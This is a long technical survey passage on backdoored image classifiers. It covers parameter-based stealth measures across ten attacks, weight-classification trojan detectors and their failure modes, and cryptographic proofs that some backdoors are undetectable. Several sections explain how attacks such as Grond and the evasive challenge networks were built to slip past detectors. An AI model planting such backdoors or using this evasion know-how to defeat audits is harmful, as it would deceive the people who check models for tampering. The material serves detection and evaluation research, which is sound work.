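| Measure | Clean images | Trigger | Benign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLC | no | no | no |
| TAC | yes | yes | no |
| TUP | yes | yes | yes |

Interpreting the results is more demanding. A UCLC of 8 means little until the evaluator knows which values are common in benign models.

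### Ten attacks under one protocol

Tajalli and colleagues applied these measures to ten attacks on image classifiers. They used the datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, which have larger images. They tested the network designs ResNet18, VGG16 and ViT-Small, a transformer. The parameter results are mainly for ResNet18, the only design for which they had all ten attacks.

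For nine of the ten attacks, the main comparison uses models trained at two poisoning rates on each of the four datasets, usually 5% and 0.3%. The tenth, DFBA, edits a trained model directly and needs no poisoned data, so it adds one model per dataset. This gives $9 \times 2 \times 4 + 4 = 76$ backdoored ResNet18 models, each trained once.

The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with a 5% poisoning rate for every attack except DFBA. The UCLC column gives the highest value across all layers. The TAC column gives the highest value in the final convolutional layer, and the TUP column gives the average over the channels in that layer.

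| Model | ASR | UCLC | UCLC minus benign value | TAC | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | – | 6.09 | 0 | – | – |
| Grond | 92.9% | 3.60 | −2.49 | 2.43 | 1.87 |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 5.60 | −0.49 | 2.14 | 3.34 |
| DFST | 100% | 6.16 | +0.07 | 6.41 | 3.70 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 6.33 | +0.24 | 10.7 | 9.30 |
| Blend | 99.8% | 6.49 | +0.40 | 3.05 | 3.68 |
| BadNets | 100% | 6.59 | +0.50 | 3.90 | 16.2 |
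| Narcissus | 100% | 7.37 | +1.28 | 6.23 | 2.15 |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 9.42 | +3.33 | 8.50 | 21.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 10.7 | +4.61 | 6.44 | 8.38 |
| DFBA | 100% | 17.8 | +11.71 | 413 | 10.2 |

Many of the differences in UCLC are too small to interpret. Tajalli and colleagues retrained models for four of the attacks with four more seeds and found that UCLC's standard deviation was typically about 17% of its mean. If benign models vary as much, the range within one standard deviation of the benign value is about 5.1 to 7.1. Eight of the 19 backdoored models for CIFAR-10, counting both poisoning rates, lie in this range. On CIFAR-100, the BadNets model with 5% poisoning had a lower UCLC than the benign model, 4.64 against 4.92, although its ASR was 100%.

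TAC also varied by about 17% between seeds, but TUP varied by only about 7% and ranked the four retrained attacks in the same order for every seed. The UCLC rankings for different seeds were essentially unrelated, so a paper that compares attacks by UCLC should train each model several times.

Poisoning fewer images did not reliably make the backdoor less conspicuous. For BadNets, TAC was higher at a poisoning rate of 0.3% than at 5% on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, it was 8.03 at 0.3% and 3.90 at 5%, while the ASR was 100% at both rates.

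### Why DFBA looks conspicuous by two measures but not the third

DFBA places its backdoor in a single channel per layer. Its UCLC is almost three times the benign value, and its TAC is nearly 40 times the next highest in the table. But its TUP is 10.2, well below the 16.2 for BadNets, so an evaluator who used only TUP would conclude that DFBA is less conspicuous than BadNets.

Tajalli and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. They calculate TUP only in the final convolutional layer, so it misses a more conspicuous channel in an earlier layer. They also average it over all the channels in that layer, which dilutes the effect of a single channel.

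The TAC results suggest that averaging matters more in this case. They come from the same final layer, where at least one DFBA channel has a TAC of 413. Suppose the corresponding benign channel has a TAC of 1 and the DFBA channel has a UCLC of 10. Its TUP is then 4,130. If the layer's other 511 channels each have a TUP of 2, the average is

$$\frac{4{,}130 + 511 \times 2}{512} \approx 10.1$$

This is close to the reported 10.2, although the TAC of 413 is the only measured value in this example. A model whose 512 channels all had a TUP of 16 would have a higher average, even though the conspicuous channel in the first model has a TUP about 258 times as high.

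The better summary depends on what the evaluator wants to find. An average can show a moderate change across many channels, while a maximum shows one extreme channel. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of channels, even in benign models, so an evaluator who uses it needs to compare it with the maxima of benign models of the same design. By reporting both numbers for every layer, the evaluator would not have to guess where the backdoor is.

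### A small value is not the same as a benign one

Tajalli and colleagues give 0 as the ideal value for UCLC and TAC in their tables, so they treat lower values as stealthier. But benign models do not have values of 0. If a channel had a UCLC of 0, its output would not depend on its input. A benign model's TAC is also normally above 0, because its channels respond to visible changes in the image, including a yellow note. If a suspect is identical to the benign reference, every ratio $R_j$ is 1 and its TUP equals its UCLC.

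Grond has the lowest UCLC in the table, so it ranks as the stealthiest attack if lower is better. If stealthiness instead means closeness to the benign value, DFST ranks first and Grond ranks seventh of the ten attacks. A detector that flags only high values would miss Grond, while one that flags unusual values in either direction might catch it.

Xu and colleagues designed Grond's training to keep UCLC low, so UCLC is not an independent test of Grond's stealthiness. TUP is not fully independent either, because it includes UCLC. In the 15 Grond models that Tajalli and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and target classes, UCLC ranged from 3.44 to 4.60, while the lowest value in 28 models with other backdoors was 6.04. Grond's TUP was also lower in every run, but its TAC overlapped with that of the other attacks. Grond therefore has a clear advantage only on UCLC and TUP,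 the two measures that are not independent of its training.

The comparison with benign models is much weaker, because the tables give only one benign UCLC for each dataset and network design. For ResNet18 at the higher poisoning rate, Grond's UCLC is below the benign value on three of the four datasets and slightly above it on Tiny-ImageNet. For VGG16, it is lower on two of three datasets. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, it is 41% lower. That would be about 2.5 standard deviations if benign models had a standard deviation of 17%, but that figure comes from backdoored models.

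One benign value is not enough to tell whether 3.60 is unusual. The same ranking argument as before gives an expected false positive rate of $2/(M+1)$ for an evaluator who flags any suspect above or below all $M$ benign models. With one benign model, the rate is 100%, because any suspect lies either above or below it. Reducing the rate to 5% takes 39 benign models. The benign models that Tajalli and colleagues trained with each new seed would be a useful start, but five models would still give a rate of 33%.

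### Failed backdoors can look stealthy

TAC and TUP are also low when a model has not learned to respond to the trigger, so low values suggest stealth only if the attack works. For example, BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, had an ASR of 73.6%, a TAC of 59.2 and a TUP of 13.9 on Imagenette at a 5% poisoning rate. At 0.3%, the TAC fell to 0.394 and the TUP to 1.56, but the ASR was only 1.02%, so the backdoor hardly worked.

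Such cases can come first in a ranking. On each of the four datasets, the ResNet18 model with the lowest TAC had an ASR below 60%, and on three of them its ASR was below 3%. The lowest TUP on Imagenette also came from a failed backdoor, a Grond model with an ASR of 1.81%.

When Tajalli and colleagues retrained WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% depending on the seed. TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with the weakest backdoors, compared with 8.9 to 9.6 in the others. The attack, dataset and poisoning rate were the same in every run, so the weaker backdoor is the likely reason for the lower TUP.

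A model with a low ASR can still have a high UCLC. The Adap-Patch model in the CIFAR-10 table has an ASR of only 30.1% but the second-highest UCLC, 10.7. UCLC can be high for reasons unrelated to whether the backdoor works, because it does not measure the response to a particular trigger.

To check their conclusions, Tajalli and colleagues repeated the rankings without the models that had an ASR below 60%, and then without those below 80%. Grond still had the smallest parameter footprint in a ranking that combines the three measures. Only one of Grond's eight models met the stricter limit, so they trained the further 14 on CIFAR-10. All 15 had an ASR of at least 80%, so failed backdoors do not explain Grond's low values. Still, an evaluator should set a minimum ASR before comparing footprints, and report how many models of each attack meet it.

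### Why the measures do not carry over directly to transformers

UCLC and TAC measure convolutional channels, which a transformer's attention layers don't have. An attention layer instead has several heads, each of which computes how strongly each part of the input draws on the others. Tajalli and colleagues therefore give no parameter measurements for ViT-Small. They suggest that future measures could use attention heads, individual neurons in the feed-forward layers or whole transformer blocks.

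TAC is easier to adapt than UCLC, because an evaluator can record how much the trigger changes the output of any component. UCLC's formula assumes that each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, whose spectral norm limits how much the layer can amplify a change. In an attention layer, the strength of the connections between parts of the input depends on the input itself, so the spectral norms of the weight matrices alone do not provide that limit.

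Xu and colleagues encountered this problem when they extended Grond to transformers. They treated each attention head as a channel and replaced UCLC with the largest singular value of the head's weights, which is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a vector. But a head can respond to many directions, and a backdoor that uses a less sensitive direction may not change the largest singular value. A low score for a head is therefore weaker evidence than a low score for a channel, and the two kinds of score are not directly comparable.

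## Detectors trained on collections of clean and backdoored models

UCLC, TAC and TUP each assume that a backdoor will show up in a particular place. An evaluator can avoid such an assumption by training a classifier on the weights of many benign and many backdoored models to distinguish the two groups. The better the classifier performs on new models, the less stealthy the attack. This kind of detector needs backdoored examples, whereas Unnervik and Marcel fitted theirs to benign networks alone.

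A detector's score on a collection of clean and backdoored models describes the method used to produce the backdoored models rather than any single model. If a detector separates 100 backdoored street-sign classifiers from 100 benign ones, the two training methods produce recognisably different weights. Someone who has downloaded one classifier can use the detector on it only if it resembles the models in the collection.

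### Building the detector

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, describe one of the simplest detectors of this type. It takes the following steps:

1. Collect benign and backdoored models with the same architecture, so that every model has the same number of weights in the same tensors.
2. If all the models started from the same base model, subtract its weights. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation to remove differences in overall scale.
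3. If the models started from different random weights, sort the values in each tensor from smallest to largest.
4. Keep the 25 tensors that best separate the two groups, and then the 1,000 most informative values within them.
5. Train a logistic regression, which multiplies each value by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the model is backdoored.
6. Test it on models that played no part in the earlier steps.

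The last step is essential because each model has far more weights than there are models in the collection. Suppose the evaluator has 25 models of each kind, and each has ten million weights that are unrelated to the backdoor. More than 1,000 of those weights would appear to separate the two groups fairly well by chance. A classifier built on them would do well on the training models but no better than guessing on new ones.

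### The ROC curve and the area under it

The detector gives each model a score, and the evaluator chooses a threshold and flags the models that score above it. Suppose three backdoored street-sign classifiers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Flag models that score at least | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 0 |
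| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. Here its height is 2/3 until the false positive rate reaches 1/4, and 1 from there on. The area under the curve (AUC) is therefore $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{4} + 1\times\tfrac{3}{4} \approx 0.92$. The AUC is also the share of backdoored–benign pairs in which the backdoored model scores higher. This is true of 11 of the 12 pairs here, and in the remaining pair the backdoored model scores 0.4 and the benign model 0.6. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

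Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of backdoored models at a low false positive rate. If one detector gives 5% of benign models higher scores than any backdoored model and ranks everything else correctly, its AUC is 0.95, but it catches no backdoored models at any false positive rate below 5%. If another detector gives 5% of backdoored models lower scores than any benign model and ranks everything else correctly, its AUC is also 0.95, but it catches 95% of backdoored models with no false positives. A paper that uses AUC to measure stealth should also report the detection rate at a low false positive rate.

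AUC also does not measure whether a detector's probabilities are well calibrated. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues explain that many early detectors classified models fairly well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so the programme eventually made AUC its main measure.

### What sorting keeps and what it loses

A linear classifier treats the twelfth weight in a tensor as the same feature in every model, but permutation symmetry means that this weight can play different roles in different models. Sorting the weights within each tensor solves this problem by making the order of the neurons irrelevant. In the four-weight example, the original network and the copy with swapped hidden units have the same sorted weights, (1, 3) and (−1, 2).

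Shuffling the weights in a network's first layer changes the function it computes but leaves the sorted weights the same. A sorted tensor contains the same information as a weight histogram with unlimited resolution. A detector that works on sorted weights therefore compares histograms, but it learns from many models which small differences matter.

Huster and colleagues tested the detector with and without sorting on seven collections of models. Four came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge ("trojan" here means backdoor), whose results Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. The other three came from TrojAI's eleventh round, in which all models of the same architecture started from the same pretrained weights.

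| Collection | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge: handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge: CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Challenge: CIFAR-100, ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Challenge: traffic signs, transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI: MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI: ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI: transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

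In three of the four challenge collections, the detector needed sorting to work well. The histograms of benign and backdoored models in these collections must therefore differ systematically, even if any two would look similar when plotted. In the TrojAI collections, the shared starting weights kept the neurons aligned, and sorting discarded useful information. It is unclear how much this matters, because the sorted version scored 0.99 on the test models for TrojAI's public leaderboard in the same round.

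### Results from TrojAI

TrojAI gave participants labelled models for training and kept the test models on its own server. The table shows the AUC of the linear detector, with and without sorting, and of a second detector described by Reese and colleagues. The second detector summarises the weights of each layer or channel with statistics such as their mean, extremes and norms, then trains a standard classifier on these summaries.

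| Round and task | Training models | Linear, unsorted | Linear, sorted | Weight statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 | – |
| 11: image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.99 | – |
| 12: malware detection | – | – | – | 0.99 |
| 13: object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 14: reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15: question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
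| 16: reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 17: malware detection | – | – | – | 0.99 |
| 18: malware detection | – | – | – | 0.72 |

The linear detector failed in round 13, where the test models had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training models. Its cross-entropy was 1.14, worse than the 0.69 it would have had by giving every model a 50% probability of being backdoored, so it often gave high probability to the wrong answer. The best other entry had an AUC of 0.93 and used trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor.

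Detectors do not always fail this way on new triggers. Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small classifiers on pictures of clothing, using two triggers. When they trained the sorted detector on one trigger and tested it on the other, its AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. Without sorting, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.63.

The linear detector has more trouble with a new architecture, because its coefficients apply only to models with matching tensors. Round 9 combined three language tasks with three architectures, so Huster and colleagues needed nine detectors and had only about 23 of the 210 training models for each. Many of the detectors performed poorly. After the models from the round's test set were added to the training data, the average AUC on another set of models was 0.77. Huster and colleagues estimate that the method generally needs about 50 training models for each architecture.

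Another TrojAI team designed detectors that ignore the order of both layers and neurons, partly to handle new architectures. These detectors often scored lower than the leading entries. On models that detect malware in PDF files, a version that used histograms of weights and eigenvalues had an AUC of 0.67. A version that used the weight matrices directly reached 0.80, apparently because the histograms discarded some of the evidence.

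Reese and colleagues also found that detection became less accurate as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They suggest that a backdoor can consist of many small weight changes in a large model but needs larger changes to individual weights in a small one. But larger models also give the detector more features, so the detector needs more example models to avoid overfitting. The lower accuracy may therefore be partly due to having too few examples.

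The programme's evaluators tested whether detectors were specialised to their own round by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. The detectors included methods other than weight analysis. Several did well in their own round and poorly in the others, although one team's detectors transferred better with each successive round. A high AUC in one round is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on models from another source.

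### From one row of weights to 13 indicators

A detector that uses only the final layer needs less training data, because that layer is small. Fields and colleagues began this line of work by finding that the average weight in the target class's row tends to be unusually high.

They explain the pattern by following one step of training. If $z$ is the list of activations entering the final layer, a training example changes the row for class $i$ by

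$$\eta\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)\,z$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $y_i$ is 1 if the example has label $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$. The change is positive only for examples labelled $i$. The "stop" row therefore grows only in response to stop signs. If the attacker puts yellow notes on every kind of sign and labels them all "speed limit", the "speed limit" row grows in response to the features of every class.

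Fields and colleagues tested the idea on 174 backdoored and 502 benign TrojAI models. For triggers that were small coloured patches, one threshold detected 98% of the backdoored models with a false positive rate of 3.8%. They chose this threshold after seeing the results, so one fixed in advance might do worse. Image-filter triggers were harder to detect. The paper's text gives a detection rate of 98% at a false positive rate of 9%, but its results table gives only 83.7% at the same false positive rate.

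The average-weight method did worse in later tests on other models. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that it detected 64% of 1,200 backdoored models and flagged 11% of 210 benign ones, even after they adjusted its thresholds for each dataset and architecture. Some attacks hardly changed the average weight of the target row and instead raised the class's bias or changed the spread of its weights.

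Yu and colleagues therefore built DFBScanner, which calculates 13 main indicators for each class. Most describe the row's average, spread or length, the class's bias, or a combination of the row and the bias. One measures how much the row's direction differs from those of the other rows. Variants, such as the number of standard deviations from the average class, bring the total to 62.

DFBScanner averages a selection of these indicators into one score per class. It flags a model if the cosine similarity between the model's profile of scores and the average profile of benign models is too low. The class with the highest score is the suspected target. The researchers chose the indicators and thresholds using a separate set of 160 benign and 864 backdoored models.

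| Test | Backdoored models | Detection rate | Benign models | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,200 | 97.17% | 210 | 0.95% |
| Full | 4,320 | 97.22% | 382 | 4.19% |

The false positive rate in the paper's abstract comes from the small test, which produced two false alarms. The full test produced 16. The small test's benign models were randomly selected from the full set, so the other 172 benign models must account for 14 false alarms, or 8%. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance, and the full test's higher rate of 4.19% is safer to quote.

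DFBScanner also performed worse on some architectures than its overall detection rate indicates. On CIFAR-10, it detected 66% of backdoors in a six-layer convolutional network and 80% in VGG16, but at least 96% in each of the other four architectures. Yu and colleagues suggest that in networks with several fully connected layers, the anomaly spreads beyond the last layer.

DFBScanner's detection rate fell by one to three percentage points on the three larger datasets when it was configured with a random half of the attacks and tested on all of them. About half of the test attacks had been used to configure it, so the drop on the other attacks alone may be about twice as large.

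### Probing the classification head at random

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a detector that tests a network's classification head, the final part that converts activations into class probabilities. HTell feeds the head random activations instead of activations from real photographs. A benign head should spread its predictions fairly evenly over the classes, whereas a backdoored one tends to favour the target class.

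For a head with a single layer, this test is closely related to the earlier ones. The score for class $i$ is $w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $h$ is the list of activations. If each activation is a random number between 0 and 1, its average is ½, so the average score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_{ij} + b_i$$

Each class's average score is half its row sum plus its bias. In the earlier example with row sums of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 4.0, the average scores without biases would be 0.5, 0.6, 0.65, 0.75 and 2.0. Converting these averages into probabilities gives the last class about 50%, compared with 20% if all five were equal.

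For architectures whose activations can be negative, HTell draws its probes from a normal distribution centred on zero. The row sum then no longer affects the average score, but a row with a larger norm produces more extreme scores. On EfficientNet, HTell detected 96.8% of backdoored models with no false positives using normally distributed probes, compared with 62.5% and a false positive rate of 10% using uniform probes.

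The researchers calibrated HTell on 85 benign and 485 backdoored models, then tested it on 426 benign and 4,850 backdoored ones. It detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged nine of the benign ones (2.11%). In a repository of 1,000 classifiers, 10 of them backdoored, a detector with these rates would flag about 10 backdoored and 21 benign models.

Those rates apply mainly to heavily poisoned models, because the tests of HTell and DFBScanner usually used a poisoning rate of 10%. In a separate test on three sizes of ResNet, HTell found all 48 backdoored models at a poisoning rate of 10%, 46 of 48 at 5% and 43 of 48 at 1%. The 0.005% attacks that Reese and colleagues cite are far below this range.

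### Why a failed detector proves little

If a detector separates new benign and backdoored models better than chance can explain, the two groups must differ. If it fails, a better detector might still succeed. TrojAI's eleventh round shows how much can depend on the detector:

| What the detector used | Result in round 11 |
|---|---|
| Average norm of the weight tensors | 50% accuracy |
| Separate norms of all the weight tensors | 64% accuracy |
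| Histograms of weights and eigenvalues, 100 bins each | AUC 0.68 |
| Sorted weights, without subtracting the base model | AUC 0.98 |
| Unsorted weights, after subtracting the base model | AUC 0.99 |

An evaluator who used only the first detector could have concluded that the backdoors left no trace in the weights. The third and fourth detectors both used information about the weight histogram, but the fourth had the exact values and could learn which parts of each tensor mattered.

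In one track of the Trojan Detection Challenge, participants submitted backdoored networks intended to evade existing detectors. The best of these detectors had an AUC of 0.941 for ordinary backdoors, 0.739 for the organisers' own evasive networks, 0.526 for the second-place entry and 0.493 for the winning entry.

The organisers then used the second-place method to produce networks for a final round, in which participants could develop new detectors. Three existing detectors had AUCs of 0.603, 0.498 and 0.490, while the three best new ones reached 1.000, 1.000 and 0.997. An evaluator who had relied on the existing detectors would have called these backdoors almost undetectable. The detectors could also run the networks on images, so the differences they found may not have been visible in the weights alone.

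A detector can also miss backdoored models because it examines the wrong part of the network. Against backdoored models designed to evade it, HTell's detection rate fell to between 5% and 54%. When the researchers applied HTell's probes one layer earlier, the detection rate rose to between 69% and 92%. They give no false positive rates for the earlier layer, so some of this improvement could come from flagging more models overall, including benign ones. DFBScanner's detection rate fell to between 2.5% and 65% in a similar test.

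### Shortcuts in model collections

A detector that separates clean models from backdoored ones may be relying on a difference other than the backdoor. If the backdoored models also trained for longer, started from different weights or used a different version of the software, the detector can learn that difference instead, which is called a shortcut. In Pallakonda and colleagues' audit, the poisoned models trained for about twice as many steps as the controls. A detector trained on a large collection with the same imbalance could achieve an AUC of 1 by measuring the length of training.

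The Trojan Detection Challenge may have had this problem. Mazeika and colleagues report that the organisers produced the backdoored networks by fine-tuning benign ones instead of training them from scratch. Unless the benign networks received the same additional training, a detector could have separated the groups without finding a backdoor. This might help explain why the linear detector had a perfect AUC on the CIFAR-100 networks without sorting, although their neurons were not aligned. A shift in most of a tensor's weights would be visible in any order.

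Testing a detector on a new trigger doesn't rule out a shortcut if the same training script produced all the backdoored models. For example, the detector for the clothing classifiers transferred from one trigger to the other, but it could have been recognising either a general effect of backdoors or some other effect of the script.

Poisoning can also create a shortcut by changing how common each label is. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of the training images, chosen evenly from all classes, and relabels them as the target. In CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the target label's share rises from 10% to 19%. In a dataset with 200 equally common classes, it rises from 0.5% to about 10.5%. A benign model trained on such uneven data might also have an unusual final row.

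Fields and colleagues considered this possibility. In their German traffic-sign data, one class had 210 training images and another had 2,250, yet neither of the two benign networks they plotted had a clear outlier. Two networks are a small sample, but DFBScanner's results are stronger evidence that label frequency is not the whole explanation. The tool detected all 64 models backdoored with DFBA and flagged none of the 64 benign models in the same test. DFBA uses no poisoned data, so it cannot change how common the labels are.

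An evaluator can test for shortcuts by running the detector on matched benign controls that also have the same label frequencies as the backdoored models. If the detector flags them too, it is responding to the training recipe. The evaluator should also keep each backdoored model and the benign model it came from on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the detector may recognise a test model because it was trained on a closely related one.

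## Statistical and computational undetectability

In the final round of the Trojan Detection Challenge, new detectors almost perfectly identified backdoored networks that existing detectors had missed. Only a proof that covers every possible detector can rule out a later detector succeeding in this way. Such a proof needs a definition of stealth that doesn't depend on any particular detector, and researchers took one from cryptography.

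### The distinguishing game

Choudhary and colleagues state the definition as a game, following Goldwasser and colleagues. A challenger tosses a fair coin and gives the evaluator a benign model for heads or a backdoored one for tails. The evaluator has all the model's weights and knows the general method of attack, but not the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random numbers. The evaluator then runs a detector and guesses how the coin landed. The detector's distinguishing advantage is

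$$\mathrm{Adv} = \big|\,2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1\,\big|$$

Guessing at random gives an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 1. Because the two kinds of model are equally likely, the advantage also equals the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate has an advantage of 0.8, while one that flags everything has an advantage of 0. The formula takes the absolute value because an evaluator can reverse the verdicts of a detector that is usually wrong.

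### The best that any detector can do

The best possible strategy is to flag a model whenever the attacker's procedure is more likely to produce it than the honest one. The advantage of this strategy is the total variation distance between the two model distributions. If $P(\theta)$ is the probability that honest training produces the model $\theta$, and $Q(\theta)$ is the same probability for the attacker's procedure, then

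$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\theta |P(\theta) - Q(\theta)|$$

For weights that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose that each procedure can produce only three models:

| Model | Honest training | Attacker's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 30% |

The total variation distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1. An evaluator who flags only model C has a detection rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%. The advantage is therefore 0.1, and the evaluator is right 55% of the time. No test of the weights can have a larger advantage. For the four-weight networks described earlier, the honest and dishonest trainers never produced the same network, so the distance is 1.

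This limit applies to a single model. If a supplier delivers 100 independently produced models, either all honest or all backdoored, the evaluator can count how many are model C. The expected count is 20 for an honest supplier and 30 for a dishonest one, and a threshold between the two classifies the supplier correctly about 88% of the time.

### From a KL divergence to a limit on accuracy

The total variation distance is hard to calculate for models with millions of weights. The KL divergence is often easier, and Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on every detector:

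$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{2}}$$

In this form, the inequality requires natural logarithms, which give the divergence in nats. The earlier histogram comparisons used bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If the KL divergence between the model distributions is 0.02 nats, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, so no detector can be right more than 55% of the time when both kinds of model are equally likely. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so it no longer restricts a detector's accuracy.

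The inequality is useful only if $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over whole models. It therefore does not apply to the divergence of 0.018 that Wang and colleagues reported between triggered and clean data. It also does not apply to the KL divergence between weight histograms, which was 0 for the four-weight networks even though the total variation distance between the two trainers was 1.

Tiny differences in individual weights can also add up. Suppose a network has 11 million independent weights, about as many as ResNet18. Each weight follows a normal distribution in benign models, and the same distribution shifted up by 0.12% of a standard deviation in backdoored models. The KL divergence for one weight is then about one millionth of a bit, which would look negligible in a paper. But because the weights are independent, their divergences add up to 11 bits, or 7.6 nats, for the whole model,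 and Pinsker's inequality no longer gives any limit.

The average weight is enough to detect the shift. The average of 11 million independent weights varies from model to model by only $1/\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.03\%$ of one weight's standard deviation, and the shift is 3.9 times as large. An evaluator who knows both distributions can put a threshold halfway between the two expected averages and classify about 97% of models correctly.

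Real weights are not independent, so the model's total divergence can be smaller or larger than the sum of the individual weights' divergences. If every weight were a copy of the first, the total would still be one millionth of a bit. The total can also be large when each weight has exactly its normal distribution, because the combination of weights can be abnormal. Suppose that two weights are each 1 or −1 with equal probability in all models, but are independent in benign models and always equal in backdoored ones. An evaluator who flags every model in which the two weights match catches all backdoored models, with a false positive rate of 50%. With 20 such pairs, flagging only models in which every pair matches reduces the false positive rate to about one in a million.

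Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) give a less artificial example in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They generated random weight matrices with a hidden pattern. Adding up the weights in any row, with a particular list of plus and minus signs, gives almost exactly zero. A standard normality test detected nothing unusual in any row of one such matrix, but it tests for lopsided or heavy-tailed values, so it could not have detected this pattern. The researchers had made all the signs plus in these experiments for convenience, so adding up each row would have exposed the pattern.

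### No detector, or no efficient detector

A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the total variation distance is close to 0. No detector can then do much better than guessing, however much computing power it uses. Computational undetectability is a weaker property because it limits only efficient detectors, whose running time is at most polynomial in the model's size. It can hold even when the total variation distance is close to 1.

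The matrices with hidden signs illustrate the gap. Each had 100 columns and between 10 and 30 rows. The hidden signs brought the sums at least 100 million times closer to zero than any of three search methods did. An honestly drawn matrix of this size would almost never contain such a pattern, so a detector that tried every list of signs would almost always be right. But there are $2^{100}$ lists, and checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that no efficient test exists for backdoors this strong, but they leave the question open.

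Proofs of computational undetectability depend on assumptions of this kind. The proofs show that an efficient detector could be used to solve another problem that researchers believe is hard.

The proofs also differ in how small the advantage has to be. Goldwasser and colleagues require it to be negligible, so it must eventually fall below $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other inverse power of $n$ as the problem size $n$ grows. Choudhary and colleagues require only that it tends to 0. An advantage of $1/\ln n$, which is 0.16 for $n = 512$, would meet this requirement. They explain that their hardness assumption cannot support a stronger result. Both definitions describe what happens as networks grow, so neither sets a maximum advantage for a network of a particular size.

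### What the three proofs cover

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Choudhary and colleagues | Bogdanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors excluded | Efficient ones | Efficient ones | All |
| Models | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Pretrained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer |
| Benign reference | The same training algorithm with honest random numbers | A benign model plus random noise | The same training algorithm with an honestly drawn first layer |
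| Hardness assumption needed for undetectability | Lattice problems or sparse PCA | Sparse PCA | None |

Lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid with many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on their difficulty for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. In sparse PCA, the task is to determine whether a cloud of random points is stretched along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. The evidence for its difficulty comes from planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random network.

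Goldwasser and colleagues compare the backdoored model with the most natural reference, the models that the same training algorithm produces without interference. This algorithm draws the hidden layer's weights at random and then trains only the output layer. The attacker runs it on the same data and interferes only with the random draw. If the hardness assumption holds, even an evaluator who has both the model and the training data cannot efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from a benign one.

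However, these models are much simpler than those used in practice. Training normally adjusts the hidden layers as well, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept that leaves this case open. An undetectable backdoor is also not necessarily powerful. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, in the lattice version, someone without the attacker's secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than the backdoor does.

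Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a much broader result, which covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. But this result applies to detectors that can only query the model. They did not try to hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights, so the result is not evidence that a parameter comparison would fail.

The white-box result suggests a countermeasure. A customer who pays a supplier to run a known training algorithm could provide the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier used them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach is also much harder to apply when the supplier contributes expertise as well as computing power.

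### Could an evaluator notice the added noise?

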